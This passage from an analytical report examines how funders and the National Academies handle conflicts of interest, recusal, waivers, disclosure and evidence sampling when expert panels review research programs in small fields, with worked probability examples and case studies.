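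Language is a smaller problem. A foreign chemist can read a Dutch group's journal articles in English, but she probably can't read the Dutch policy reports or court decisions that cite them, so she may have to rely on the group's own account of its influence on society. To judge that influence, the panel needs someone who reads Dutch, who will usually be less of an outsider.

### Balancing opposed camps

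When a field has split into camps, a funder may not find anyone who knows the subject but has no opinion on the dispute. It can then appoint people from each side. The IAP accepts that a panel may need one strong view to balance another. Somebody still has to decide which camps to include and how many seats each gets.

The Academies faced this problem with their study of primates in NIH-funded research, which Congress had requested. Newer methods, such as computer models and lab-grown cells that imitate organs, might replace some of that research. Three groups opposed to primate research counted how many committee members had worked with animals.

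| Who counted | Committee | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Animal Welfare Institute | 13 provisional members | 10 had used animals in research, many of them primates |
| PETA | 15 provisional members | 10 had published experiments on monkeys, and 8 had received NIH money for such work |
| NAVS | 16 final members | 12 had careers that benefited at least partly from research with primates |

The counts come from the Animal Welfare Institute's article, PETA's *Help Save Monkeys* and NAVS's *A Dereliction of Duty*. The institute counted work with animals of any kind, while PETA and NAVS counted work with primates, so the figures don't show a trend. *NASEM Nonhuman Primate Committee Hosts First Public Meeting* (Charalambakis, 2022) gives the committee's first roster as 15 members, including a drug company toxicologist whom FASEB had nominated. The National Academies' project page records that one member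 resigned in April 2022 and two joined in July, which brought the committee to 16.

All three groups campaign against animal experiments, but the biographies support their main point. At least five of the final members worked with primates and had current NIH funding. One drew most of his salary from competitively awarded NIH grants and ran a primate radiation program funded until 2027. Two others were core scientists at NIH-supported national primate research centers. These members had an obvious professional interest in the answer, though they would not necessarily have lost money if the committee had favored other methods.

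The Academies nevertheless declared conflicts of interest for only three members, all of whom developed alternatives to animal research. One had a financial interest in an organoid company, one was chief scientific officer of a company selling computer simulations, and one had patents and a company in organs-on-chips. When only two of these conflicts had been declared, the Animal Welfare Institute concluded that the Academies worried about bias in only one direction.

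In the final report, the National Academies explained that the committee needed the experience of the three members with conflicts, and that they could not find anyone equally qualified who was available and had no conflict. They therefore called the conflicts unavoidable, published them and let the members serve. They also stressed that declaring a conflict is not a judgment of someone's character or ability to be objective.

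The difference between the two groups is less arbitrary under the Academies' definitions than the institute suggested. A share in a company is a financial interest, while an ordinary NIH grant generally falls under the merit exemption. The declarations also didn't cause any supporters of alternatives to lose their seats. But readers of the report learn that three supporters of alternatives had conflicts and may assume that everyone else was neutral, because the Academies didn't explain why scientists at primate centers had no conflicts under its definitions. A short explanation of both decisions would have helped.

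The Academies can also reasonably argue that a committee can't describe primate research without members who have done it. Several members had ties to both sides. Graham, for example, had worked on reducing and refining animal use, and the executive from the simulation company had earlier helped develop transplant procedures in primates. Counting everyone who has ever used an animal as a supporter of primate research ignores these differences.

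The committee also heard from people outside its membership. According to the account of its methods, the National Academies held public sessions in August and November 2022 that included people who developed or used alternatives, and the committee reviewed published research on those methods and comments from the public. Outside reviewers then checked the draft, as is usual at the Academies. These safeguards help, but they don't replace balanced membership, because the committee decides what to do with the evidence.

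The membership may also have affected which evidence the committee collected. NAVS counted 45 experts who spoke at public sessions and judged that 38 had benefited in their careers from using primates. Because no complete record of primate research existed, the committee surveyed NIH-funded researchers who used primates, but it did not run a similar survey of people developing alternatives. The survey asked primate users about their future needs, and few were likely to say they would need fewer primates.

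In 2023 the National Academies' *Gaps in the Systems That Support NIH-Funded Research Using Nonhuman Primates* concluded that no alternative could fully replace primates at the time. The committee's chair called for an adequate domestic supply of the animals and for further development of alternatives. NAVS called the report propaganda. The conclusion about replacement is weak evidence of bias, because a more balanced committee could easily have reached it too. The call for an adequate supply deserves more suspicion, since it would benefit some of the committee's members.

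Part of the dispute was over how to read the charge. The Academies had to examine the present role of primates, for which primate researchers are the obvious experts. But three of the four topics on the future concerned alternatives or cooperation with the people developing them. A committee with 12 members from one camp may be well suited to the first task but badly suited to the second. The Academies could have used two panels, or given the second task to a group with more toxicologists, statisticians and developers of alternatives.

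Balance can be hard to check even when an institution is committed to it, as an older dispute shows. *Research Issues* (Schmidt, 2006) describes a study of 21 Academies committees by the Center for Science in the Public Interest, an advocacy group. The study found that at least 56 of the 320 committee members had financial ties to a relevant company or industry within five years. The Academies replied that excluding all such people would make it nearly impossible to recruit experts, and that they could balance a member with a distinct bias by adding someone with the opposite view.

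The group's other figures cast some doubt on how often that happened. It found 66 members with a history of taking positions favorable to industry and only nine closely aligned with environmental or public-interest organizations. The two numbers are not quite comparable, because someone can criticize industry without belonging to such an organization. The group also found no evidence that members' ties had altered a committee's conclusions. But the Academies relied on balance as their remedy, and the difficulty of recruiting was not an adequate explanation for such a large gap.

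Splitting a panel equally between rival camps isn't always best. If nine-tenths of a field uses one method, a panel that reflects the field will reproduce its habits, but an evenly split panel may give a weak minority view more credit than it deserves. Two equal camps can also block each other, or agree on a report so vague that neither objects to it. It is better to give each camp a few seats and fill at least half the panel with people who belong to neither, so that each camp has to persuade outsiders. On a twelve-seat panel, for instance, each camp could have three seats, leaving six for experts from adjacent fields, users and an evaluation specialist.

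The funder still has to choose the three people from each side, and might be tempted to pick weak or unusually agreeable ones from the side it likes less. It could ask each camp to name several opponents it considers competent and fair, and consider those people first. In a small field the camps know each other well enough to do this, and a camp will find it harder to dismiss a scientist it recommended if she judges against it.

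## Handling the conflicts that remain

Even a carefully chosen panel in a small field will include people with ties to the program. The funder must then decide what each of them may read, discuss and vote on. The restrictions range from keeping a member away from one file to letting an insider speak to the panel but not join it. A funder can also let someone with a conflict take part fully if it grants a waiver or discloses the conflict to the public.

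### Recusal from single files

Under the DOE Office of Science guidance, a member of a committee of visitors (COV) must skip any file from her own institution or on work she took part in. She also may not see the reviews of a proposal that she once reviewed for DOE. But she could apparently still judge how the resulting project turned out, and if she advised DOE to fund it, she has a past opinion to defend.

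NSF briefs its visitors on conflicts before giving them access to any files, according to its *2022 BIO IOS COV Report* (2022). If a visitor later reports a tie, the program officer decides what the visitor should do next. Under DOE's form for its basic energy sciences program, the director of the office that runs the program decides.

The person who rules on a visitor's conflict may work for the program under review. A director who thinks a visitor is unfair could easily treat her old collaboration with an applicant more seriously than a friendlier visitor's. DOE's lawyers get involved if there are questions about a conflict, which helps, but somebody has to raise the question first. A funder could instead give these decisions to the panel's chair or to a lawyer outside the program, and record who skipped which files and why.

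Nobody can check every tie centrally. The *Ethics Program Inspection Report* (2026) from the federal Office of Government Ethics (OGE) counts 22,795 temporary government employees on NSF's committees and boards in 2025, most of whom presumably sat on proposal panels. NSF had three full-time ethics officials and 56 part-time ones. In OGE's sample, NSF reviewed 80% of these members' financial reports on time, meaning within 60 days and before their first meeting. All of them had received ethics training, but recusal still depends mostly on members recognizing their own conflicts.

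### When recusal runs out of readers

Recusal works only while enough members remain to read each file. Take a panel of nine in which every file needs three readers without a conflict, and let p be the chance that any one member has a conflict with any one file. If the conflicts are independent of each other, then:

Chance of at least three clear readers = 1 − p⁹ − 9(1 − p)p⁸ − 36(1 − p)²p⁷

The subtracted terms are the chances that exactly zero, one or two members can read the file. The last column of the table applies the result to a sample of 276 files, the number that NSF gave its biology visitors in 2022.

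| Chance of conflict per member | Average number of clear readers | Files with at least three | Expected files short of readers, out of 276 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 7.2 | 99.97% | Fewer than 1 |
| 40% | 5.4 | 97.5% | 7 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 91.0% | 25 |
| 60% | 3.6 | 76.8% | 64 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 53.7% | 128 |
| 80% | 1.8 | 26.2% | 204 |

Coverage barely changes at first and then drops quickly. An agency that has used recusal for years in large fields may never have seen it fail, and could reasonably assume it will also work in small fields.

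Adding members raises coverage only slowly. If each member has a 70% chance of a conflict on any given file, the panel would need 19 members to give 95% of files three readers without conflicts. The funder could instead accept two such readers per file, which would raise coverage for the original nine members from 54% to 80%. Neither change guarantees that those readers understand the work in the file. If a topic has two specialists on the panel and each has a 20% chance of a conflict, at least one of them can read 96% of the files on that topic. At 70%, that falls to 51%, and the panel has to rely on members from other specialties for the rest.

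The calculation also assumes that members' conflicts are independent of one another. Real conflicts cluster, because a large collaboration or a famous laboratory has ties to many panelists. Suppose 25 of 100 files come from one big collaboration, and seven of the nine members have recently written papers with it. Those files produce 175 conflicts, and five more scattered among the other files bring the total to 180 out of 900 pairings of member and file, or 20%. At that rate, the formula gives almost perfect coverage. But all 25 of the collaboration's files have only two clear readers, so actual coverage is 75%, and the panel can't properly review what may be the program's largest investment.

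It can also help if conflicts are concentrated in some of the members. If six of nine members have conflicts with every file and three have none, the average conflict rate is 67%, yet every file has three readers without a conflict. But with 276 files, those three would each have to read all 276, rather than the 92 each member would read if the whole panel could share the work equally. The review would also depend on the judgment of three people, because the other six would not have seen any of the evidence.

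Before appointing anyone, a funder can check whether each file will have enough readers without conflicts. It can match its list of applicants against each panel candidate's employer and recent co-authors, then count the clear readers for each file. Knowing which files fall short, and how much money they represent, is much more useful than knowing the average conflict rate.

### Withdrawing from a topic or a verdict

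Some conflicts affect more than one file. A visitor who has spent ten years developing a method has an interest in how the panel judges every project that uses it, including projects by people she has never met. She would do better to withdraw from the whole topic by leaving the room for that discussion and not drafting that part of the report.

DOE's form goes further than its rules on individual files, requiring visitors to withdraw from any committee activity that could have a "direct and predictable effect" on organizations they are associated with. A strict reading might stop a professor from joining a recommendation to enlarge a program that funds her university. DOE can't usually mean that, since it allows grantees to fill most of the seats. It could argue that the effect on one university is neither direct nor predictable, because such a recommendation must pass through the advisory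 committee, the agency and Congress before it affects anyone's grant. That argument is weaker for a recommendation to close a particular facility.

A panel quickly runs short of specialists when members withdraw from topics. The twelve-person volcano panel described earlier had four gas specialists, two of them grantees, and could give each of four topics two readers. If each grantee withdraws from the topic of her grant, and those topics differ, two of the four topics are left with a single specialist, a reliance on one person that DOE tries to avoid. The remaining specialist should at least have to explain her judgment to the statistician and the other outsiders in enough detail for them to question it.

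Panelists who are grantees can also end up judging each other's work. Even if each leaves the room while the panel discusses their own topic, each knows that the other will help judge it. Both may then be more lenient than they would otherwise have been, even without an agreement. The chair can reduce this risk by having someone who isn't a grantee give the first assessment of each grantee's topic.

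Recusing a panelist from individual projects does not remove her conflict when the panel judges the whole program, because that verdict also covers those projects. Only recusal from the verdict itself would remove it. If each member of a nine-person panel has a 70% chance of a tie to the program, this would leave an average of 2.7 people to decide.

Panel members with ties to the program could write the technical findings on topics where they have no conflict, and the few members without ties could use those findings to reach the overall verdict. This keeps most of the specialists' knowledge but doesn't remove their influence, because someone who describes forty projects as "promising" has already done much to settle the verdict. The funder should therefore ask the members with ties for specific findings, such as whether an instrument met its stated accuracy.

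### NSF's stricter rule

In 2026 NSF moved away from recusal for the panels that review grant proposals. The change is odd because NSF had just sounded as if it planned to relax its conflict-of-interest policies. *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review* (Cobb, 2026) reports that Micah Cheatham, NSF's chief management officer, told the National Science Board on February 25 that NSF had trouble recruiting reviewers in fields with small research communities or rapidly developing technologies. He said NSF would start to address this by revising those policies.

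Under the August 3 rule mentioned earlier, which the Biophysical Society reported in June, one institutional conflict was instead to keep staff and reviewers off the entire panel, not just out of one discussion. NSF said it wanted to make its policies consistent across the agency. It may also have wanted a simpler rule, since staff have to track every recusal and NSF had lost about a third of its staff in 18 months. NSF might also intend to relax other rules, such as the four-year limit on co-authors, but the June announcement gives no sign of that.

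For example, a field might have 120 people, three at each of 40 universities, and a competition might draw 24 applicants from it, each from a different university. The applicants can't review their own competition, which leaves 96 people.

| Arrangement | People eligible for each panel |
|---|---:|
| One panel, with recusal from single proposals | 96 |
| One panel, with the August rule | 48 |
| Two panels of 12 proposals each, with the August rule | 72 |

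The August rule also bars each applicant's two colleagues, which halves the pool. Under the old rule, each of those 48 colleagues would have sat out the review of one proposal out of 24. NSF can recover half of them by dividing the proposals between two panels, because someone whose university has a proposal before one panel can sit on the other. But then it has to organize two meetings, and nobody compares all 24 proposals. In a large field, losing 48 people would make little difference to NSF.

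The rule probably doesn't cover COVs, because the society describes it as applying to "any grant review panel", and a COV looks at decisions that NSF has already made. But NSF's January 2026 form applies the same list of ties to proposal panelists and COV members, and an agency that wants consistency might later treat them alike. That form, issued seven months before the new rule was due to start, still requires both groups to stop and report when a conflict comes up, and doesn't bar them from the whole job.

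Even if COVs are exempt, they will see the effects in the files. NSF may rely more on individual written reviews when it can't fill a panel. It now requires only two outside reviews. According to University of Utah's *Changes to NSF Peer Review Process*, in the rare cases when NSF can't get even those, an NSF employee with enough expertise and no conflict may write one of the two. That employee may be the program officer who handles the proposal. This seems most likely to happen in small fields. A COV is supposed to check how the program officer used the reviewers' advice, but in such a file she would have written half of that advice herself. Visitors should ask how many files used the exception, and read all of them if there are only a few.

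### Waivers

American ethics law also allows an agency to keep someone with a conflict by granting a waiver, which is written permission to work on a matter despite a financial interest in it. Without a waiver, doing that work would be a crime for government employees, including NSF's visitors. NSF tells visitors that its ethics officials may be able to authorize a waiver in some situations.

The conflict-of-interest statute, section 208 of the federal criminal code, has two relevant tests for waiving a conflict. For employees in general, the official who appointed them must find that the interest isn't substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of their work. For a temporary employee on a federal advisory committee, the official may instead certify that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential for a conflict.

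The second test is much easier to meet in a small field. A scientist whose university receives a tenth of a program's money has a substantial interest by most standards, but she may also be one of three people who understand a particular detector. But it isn't clear that a COV member can use this test because, as DOE points out, a COV is a subcommittee and doesn't itself meet the legal definition of an advisory committee. So an agency's lawyers might insist on the harder test or look for another exemption.

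Many ties in a small field aren't financial. A visitor and a grantee who wrote a paper together three years ago may have no money to gain from the review. Federal impartiality rules allow an agency to authorize the visitor's participation after weighing its need for her against the concern that a reasonable person would question her fairness. An agency can therefore approve a co-author more easily than someone whose employer holds the grant, even if the co-author is more biased.

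A waiver protects the member from prosecution and shows that an official considered the conflict, but it does not make her judgment more reliable. Justifying the need for her may also become a formality, because in a field of eighty people an official can truthfully write "few others have this expertise" about almost anyone.

A private foundation doesn't need a waiver under this law to appoint a grantee to its own review panel, but it could follow a similar procedure. It could record the grantee's tie, list the people it asked first and why they couldn't serve, and limit her in writing to the tasks it needs her for. Her knowledge of a detector, for example, is a reason to let her assess the detector but not to let her vote on the program's budget.

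### Publishing an unavoidable conflict

The National Academies work under a different legal test, which Congress added to the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1997. They must make their best efforts to avoid appointing anyone with a conflict relevant to the committee's work, unless they determine that the conflict is unavoidable and disclose it promptly and publicly. They applied the same test to nearly all their report-writing committees, including those the law doesn't cover.

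If the Academies ignore the test and so fail to appoint a committee as the law requires, the agency that paid for the study may not use the committee's advice. This gives the agency a good reason to care about procedure. But the law lets the Academies decide which conflicts are unavoidable, and they only have to make their "best efforts".

Whether a conflict is unavoidable depends largely on how the Academies describe the seat. A committee can probably find "an expert on organs-on-chips" who has no company, but almost certainly not if the expert must have brought such a device to market. A funder could write down what each seat requires before it looks at candidates. Otherwise it may choose a person first and then describe the seat so that nobody else fits.

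The study of wasted drugs, mentioned earlier, shows how little a reader can learn from these declarations. The Academies disclosed conflicts for two of the 14 members, but the Project On Government Oversight counted at least seven with ties to drug companies among the other 12. These ties were more awkward because the committee advised against trying to recover the cost of discarded drugs, which suited the manufacturers. But Congress ordered the manufacturers to pay Medicare refunds later the same year.

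The committee's advice is only weak evidence of bias, because an economist with no industry money could also argue that companies would respond to refunds by raising their prices. The watchdog's count also included past ties, which the Academies did not regard as conflicts unless they could still affect a member's behavior. That defense is fair for a consulting contract that ended years ago but weak for the member who was working as an expert witness for Merck while he served, because the Academies' own policy named expert testimony among the financial interests that deserved particular attention. The Academies could still have judged that the lawsuit had nothing to do with vial size, but readers could not tell whether anyone had considered it.

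The Academies had faced a similar dispute over genetically engineered crops. In 2016 a committee of 20 reported finding no good evidence that eating these crops was riskier than eating conventional ones. The next year Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University and Tim Schwab of Food & Water Watch, an advocacy group critical of the crops, published an analysis in *PLOS ONE*. They found that six of the 20 members had financial conflicts, such as patents or research money from companies, and that the report disclosed none of them. They added that the Academies had received donations from companies that sold the crops.

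The Academies replied that every member had complied with their conflict-of-interest policy. They said the critics were unfair to substitute their own idea of a conflict for the one in that policy.

Both sides had a point, because they were answering different questions. Krimsky and Schwab judged the committee by roughly the standard that journals use, under which authors disclose any tie that a reader might want to know about and then publish anyway. The Academies were deciding whom to exclude and sensibly set a high threshold for that, but they used the same threshold to decide what to disclose. A member whose tie counted as a conflict had to leave unless the Academies declared the conflict unavoidable, and the Academies told the public nothing about ties that fell slightly short.

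A funder would do better to set two thresholds, a low one for disclosing a conflict and a high one for excluding a member. It could then publish that a member held a company grant until 2014 without implying that she should not have served. However, some experts will refuse to have their finances published, and a list of forty trivial ties can hide the one that matters. Limiting the list to ties with the program, its grantees and their direct competitors would probably keep it readable.

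The Academies have since changed their practice, though not in this way. In 2017 they appear to have started printing declarations of unavoidable conflicts in the reports themselves, where readers are much more likely to see them than on a project's web page. But the merit exemption that came with their 2021 policy may have made declarations less informative for program reviews, because a grantee whose funding is exempt has no conflict to declare. A panel could include five of the program's grantees, and its report could declare no conflicts. The Academies collect much of the information that a fuller public list would need, but the form candidates fill in is confidential.

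Disclosure is most useful when readers can act on it. A reader who learns that a panel member has a grant from the program can discount that member's opinion, but a panel normally publishes one joint report, and outsiders cannot tell which sentences the member influenced. The funder could fix part of this by stating who drafted each section and who withdrew from it. Readers could then see whether the praise for a particular method came from the people who use it.

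### Insiders as witnesses

A panel can question someone who has indispensable knowledge but too large a stake to be a member. The Academies' 2003 policy allowed this for people whose own work was the main subject of a committee's review. Similarly, an employee of a sponsoring agency ordinarily could not be a member but could act as the agency's liaison.

They made an exception for some employees of sponsors, often scientists at national laboratories. Such a person could become a full member if she had unique expertise, took no part in the agency's decisions about the study or its expected results, and would not compromise the committee's independence or appear to. Committees in a small field might need this exception fairly often. But if a committee only needs to know how a detector behaves at low temperatures, it can consult her briefly and appoint someone else as a member.

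COVs already use witnesses, although DOE doesn't call them that. Program managers give presentations, meet with the COV's subgroups, and stay available for questions. Staff may also check the draft report for factual errors. Involving the managers is sensible because they know why they made each decision, but they are also the people under review. DOE's guidance doesn't provide for rejected applicants or former grantees to speak. A COV that hears only from managers will tend to accept their account of a disputed decision because it has no other.

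Taking away an insider's vote removes only a small part of her influence. If two grantees on a panel of twelve always vote together, they can create a majority only when the other ten are split five to five, and can force a tie only when the others are split six to four against them. Many panels don't vote at all, but redraft the report until everyone can sign it. An insider's influence comes mainly from being in the room during the drafting, where she can get a sentence softened late in the day, when the others are tired, or call a criticism naive when nobody present knows enough to disagree. She can't do this if she serves only as a witness and leaves before the panel deliberates.

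Outsiders can also examine an expert's evidence more easily when she is a witness rather than a member. For federally funded studies, the law requires the Academies to give the public access to written material presented to a committee and to publish summaries of certain closed meetings. If a witness claims in writing that no other laboratory could have done the work, another laboratory can read the claim and object. Outsiders would not hear the same claim if a member made it in a closed session.

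The arrangement fails if the panel knows too little to question what it hears. Twelve outsiders may find a confident specialist plausible and write down what she told them. She has then in effect decided the matter, although she had no vote and her name is not on the report. A panel needs at least a couple of members who can tell when a technical answer is evasive. For this reason, the volcano panel kept four specialists as members, including two grantees, instead of hearing them all as witnesses.

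Putting the same questions to witnesses who want different verdicts also helps. The foundation could ask a grantee and a critic of gas-based forecasting which eruption the method should have predicted but didn't, and let each reply in writing to the other's answer. If they agree on the eruption but disagree about why the method missed it, the panel has a much narrower question, which it may be able to settle from the gas records.

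## Giving the panel evidence it can check

When a panel has heard from both a grantee and a critic, gas records are useful because members can read them without deciding whom to trust, which matters most in a small field. A claim that a project is excellent is only as reliable as the person making it, but anyone with the calibration data can check whether a sensor drifted by 2% in a month.

A hypothetical example shows how partiality can make a panelist's praise less informative. Suppose half of a program's projects are technically sound, and a grantee on the panel praises 90% of the sound ones but also 60% of the unsound ones. Her praise raises the chance that a project is sound only from 50% to 60%, because 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. Praise from an outsider who approves 80% of sound projects and 20% of unsound ones would raise it to 80%. The grantee's criticism is more informative than her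 praise, because if she calls a project unsound, there is an 80% chance that she is right. Nobody knows these percentages for a real panelist, so a panel should prefer claims that don't depend on them.

Evidence of this kind still leaves room for bias, because somebody has to choose what the panel sees.

### What visitors receive

In its 2021 guidance, the DOE Office of Science lists the material that a COV should get:

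- the calls for proposals, with summaries of the outcomes;
- a description of how the program reviewed proposals;
- counts of proposals received, awarded and declined;
- counts of new, renewed and terminated awards;
- summaries of each topic, including the impact and quality of the research;
- examples of results, such as research highlights;
- the last COV report and the program's reply.

Visitors can also open individual files, read interim reports on grants and ask for final reports. According to NSF's *Core Questions and Report Template* for 2008, a file at the agency usually holds the outside reviews, any panel summary or site visit report, the program officer's analysis and the staff's diary notes. So a visitor can follow a decision from the first review to the final reasons for it.

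Staff wrote most of these records before the review, for other purposes, and can't easily improve them afterwards. But the program presumably prepares the summaries of impact and the examples of results with the visitors in mind.

A new COV can't learn from the last COV's report and NSF's reply whether NSF acted on the recommendations. In 2003 the NSF Office of Inspector General found that NSF had to state what it planned to do about each recommendation, but not whether it had done it. To find out what had happened to 40 recommendations, the auditors had to ask program managers, who said they had acted on 24. A COV that gets only the reply also has to take the managers' word. The auditors wanted NSF to give each new COV a written record of what had happened since the last COV.

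### Drawing the sample of files

At the time of the inspector general's review, NSF required each sample to include awarded, declined, withdrawn and borderline proposals, along with any that NSF had returned as inappropriate. It did not require random sampling or any other method, and methods varied even within a directorate. NSF's 2008 template asked staff to state how they had selected the files, and DOE requires the COV's report to do so. This disclosure helps readers, but a program whose staff picked the files could meet either requirement by saying so.

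If the panel draws its files at random from a large program, the chance that it misses every faulty one is:

Chance of missing them all = (1 − f)ⁿ

Here f is the share of files that are faulty and n is the number the panel reads.

| Share of files that are faulty | Panel reads 30 | Panel reads 60 | Panel reads 120 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 74% | 55% | 30% |
| 2% | 55% | 30% | 9% |
| 5% | 21% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
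| 10% | 4.2% | 0.2% | Under 0.01% |

If 5% of files are faulty, a panel that reads 60 at random has a 4.6% chance of picking no faulty ones. A panel that finds no faults in its 60 files can therefore be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the files are faulty. It can't rule out a rate of 1%, because at that rate a random sample of 60 is more likely than not to contain no faulty files.

A panel can't reliably estimate the share of faulty files from a hand-picked sample. If a program has 1,000 files and 50 are faulty, its staff can choose all 60 files for a sample from the 950 good ones. Even honest staff may choose an unrepresentative sample, because complete files about interesting projects are the easiest to present.

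The panel should decide what counts as a fault before it starts reading. Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gave good examples in its *National Science Foundation Management Review of Research Grant Award Recommendations*. Some of the records it examined lacked evidence that staff had properly considered reviewers' objections, or that they had chosen qualified reviewers.

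The calculation also assumes that readers notice every fault. If they notice only half, as could easily happen when outsiders read a small field's files, the chance of finding no faults in 60 files rises from 4.6% to 22%.

Faulty files are easier to find in a small program. If five of 100 files are faulty, a random sample of 60 will miss all five less than 1% of the time, and the panel could instead read all 100. DOE's guidance allows a program to open every file to its committee of visitors.

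A random sample can represent a program's decisions only if the list it is drawn from is complete. GAO's *Accountability in the National Science Foundation's Review Process for Grant Awards* (1978) found that NSF had set up internal boards to check its grant decisions but had excluded some grants from their review. A panel can check the program's list of awards against public records. To check the list of refusals, it needs the log of incoming proposals, because the public never sees refusals.

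If the panel samples awards and refusals at different rates, it also has to weight the results. Suppose a program made 200 awards and 800 refusals, and the panel reads 30 of each. It finds faults in six awards and three refusals, which is 15% of the 60 files it read. But the fault rates are 20% for awards and 10% for refusals, and there are four times as many refusals, so the weighted estimate for the whole program is 12%.

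The simplest safeguard is to have the chair draw the files with a random number generator after the program has handed over its full list. Staff can then suggest files they think are important, and visitors can add any that look odd. DOE already lets visitors choose extra files from the full lists. The panel should leave out both kinds of added files when it estimates the fault rate.

### Highlights chosen by staff

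Highlights cause the same problem when a panel judges results. Suppose two programs have each made 400 grants, and 200 projects succeeded in the first but only 20 in the second. If each program's staff present their 20 best projects, the panel will see 20 successes from each. A random sample of 20 projects from each program would contain about ten successes from the first and one from the second.

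The NSF Advisory Committee for GPRA Performance Assessment (2005) judged the whole agency's progress under the 1993 performance law and found "significant achievement" on every indicator it assessed except one. NSF later explained that a significant part of this assessment depended on highlights that program officers had written about "outstanding accomplishments". The committee could also consult COV reports and grantees' own project reports, and the one exception suggests that it didn't approve whatever it received. But an agency that makes thousands of grants a year can always find some outstanding ones, so the committee's verdict is weak evidence about the typical grant.

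A panel should still look at highlights, because much of a research program's value may come from one or two projects, and a random sample of 20 projects out of 400 would miss any particular one 95% of the time. The panel can use highlights to learn how good the best work was and a random sample to learn what usually happened. For each highlight, it should also check that the grant paid for the work, because a scientist with three funders may appear in three sets of highlights.

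### What declined proposals can show

A panel that reads only awards can't tell whether the program turned down similar proposals with equally good reviews, or which approaches it chose not to support.

The panel can also search for later papers and grants to find out what became of the refused projects. If someone else paid for a project and it succeeded, the reviewers may have misjudged it, though its success also shows that the work didn't need this program's money. If someone tried the idea and it failed, the refusal has some support. If nobody tried it, the panel learns almost nothing, because the refusal may have ended the project. This is probably the usual outcome in a field with a single funder.

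Suppose the foundation that funds volcano forecasting ranked 120 proposals and paid for the top 40. Its reviewers saw little difference between the proposals ranked 31 to 40 and those ranked 41 to 50, so comparing these two groups is a reasonable way to estimate what the money achieved. But with only ten projects in each group, a difference of six successes to four could easily be luck, so the foundation would have to combine results from several rounds of grants.

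Even a clear difference wouldn't show that the foundation had chosen well, since almost any competent group will publish more with a grant than without one. To judge the choices, the panel needs an outcome the grant did not affect. Li did this in a study of the NIH by counting papers that appeared too soon for the grant to have paid for them.

Confidentiality limits what the panel can publish. NSF told its visitors to keep specific information about declined proposals out of their reports, so readers could not check individual cases. A panel can still publish totals, such as how many declined proposals had reviews as good as those of the weakest funded proposal.

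### Two recent National Academies reviews

Two National Academies reviews from 2026 used very different evidence. For *An Assessment of the National Institute of Standards and Technology*, a panel visited five divisions of NIST's Physical Measurement Laboratory, which maintains the country's standards for quantities such as mass, temperature and radiation. The panel relied mainly on its members' expertise. *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense*, which covers two programs that reserve part of the department's research budget for small companies, also used a large data analysis.

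| | NIST laboratory | Defense small-business programs |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | 24 volunteers | 17 members by the end |
| Material | NIST's documents and presentations, laboratory tours and talks with staff, over three days in September 2025 | Eleven sources of data, including contracts, patents and private investment, plus presentations by staff and companies |
| Main findings | Outstanding work, threatened by staff shortages, failing buildings and old instruments | The programs bring small companies into defense research, and Congress should make them permanent |
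| Stated limits | Qualitative method; not every project covered; no judgment on whether the laboratory does the right research | Correlation rather than causation; incomplete records of applications and subcontracts; no classified data |

The NIST panel defined its terms of praise in an appendix. "World-class", for example, means among the best in the world "to the panel's knowledge". This is candid, but it gives readers little to check except the members' credentials. The panel also found that one division's calibration and research were as good as or better than those of other leading national measurement institutes. None of the 24 members was listed as working at such an institute abroad. Readers could have checked the claim if the panel had published NIST's measurement errors beside those of the foreign institutes.

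The panel's criticisms are easier to verify than its praise. A flood kept members out of some laboratories, and temporary cooling systems couldn't cope with the September heat. The panel also reported a leak directly above an expensive laser. NIST's staff may have chosen their best work to present, but the flood was outside their control. The review is therefore good evidence that the buildings need repair and weaker evidence that the research is outstanding. The panel's chair wrote that the staff had impressed members, and asked readers to take any criticism "in that light".

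The Defense committee could check much more because the National Academies obtained records of 71,146 applications from fiscal years 2019 to 2023, of which the department had funded about 23%. The records had gaps, such as the roughly 14% of applications to the larger program that did not show which stage of funding the company wanted.

The committee's main comparison, based on public spending records from 2012 to 2020, was between 5,919 companies that had won at least one of the awards and more than 34,000 others that had done research for the federal government without winning one. The winners were about 20 percentage points more likely to get other defense contracts and 28 points more likely to get other defense research money.

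Another team could repeat this comparison with different assumptions. That is valuable because research on small-business grants is a fairly small field, and the committee cited studies by at least four of its own members. Readers who doubt those members' neutrality can still test their figures.

The comparison has a serious weakness because the other companies weren't rejected applicants. A company that applies to the Defense Department has already decided that it wants defense work, while many of the 34,000 may have been content to work for other agencies. The committee thought these companies would probably want such a large customer, but an application is much better evidence of interest. The committee adjusted for differences between companies, but only those the records showed. Its data on unfunded applications began in 2019, too late to follow those companies for long in an analysis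 that ended in 2020.

The committee acknowledged that its analysis "reveals correlation rather than causation". It then recommended making the programs permanent, citing their "demonstrated impacts", a stronger claim than the comparison can support. In April 2026, Congress instead extended the programs through September 2031 (Cohen, Feldman and Stern, 2026, *Nurturing America's Seed Fund*).

Missing records also limited the committee. The department does not systematically track the later contracts that grow out of these awards, or how close each technology is to use when an award begins and ends. The committee had to use a company's other defense funding as a substitute, though some of it may have been unrelated to the original project. Cohen and colleagues report that the new law includes provisions on data about the companies that win awards, which may help the next review.

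### Extra evidence for small fields

A program with forty grants can't compare thousands of companies, but it can collect other evidence that doesn't depend on one person's reputation.

**Recorded predictions.** When a funder makes a grant, it can ask the applicant, the program officer and a skeptic to write down how likely the project is to reach a specific result by a specific date. The panel can later score these predictions by squaring the gap between each stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), then averaging the squares. If a program officer gave all 40 projects an 80% chance and 20 succeeded, her score would be (20 × 0.2² + 20 × 0.8²) ÷ 40 = 0.34, where lower is better. A prediction of 50% for every project would have scored 0.25.

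Predictions make it harder for anyone to redefine success after seeing the results. They also protect risky projects, because a failure is little reason to fault a program officer who gave the project a 10% chance of succeeding. Applicants may respond by promising only easy results, so the panel should also ask whether each target was worth reaching.

A funder that recorded no predictions may still have the original reviewers' objections on file, written before anyone knew how the projects would turn out. A panel can list the specific warnings, such as that a sensor would corrode, and check which came true. If several did, the panel should ask why the program officer set them aside.

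When specialists disagree about a result, the panel can ask a supporter and a critic to each write a short opinion. Each specialist should cite the data behind every claim and name a finding that would change their mind. A statistician or an expert from a related field can then identify which disagreements existing data could settle and which depend on judgment.

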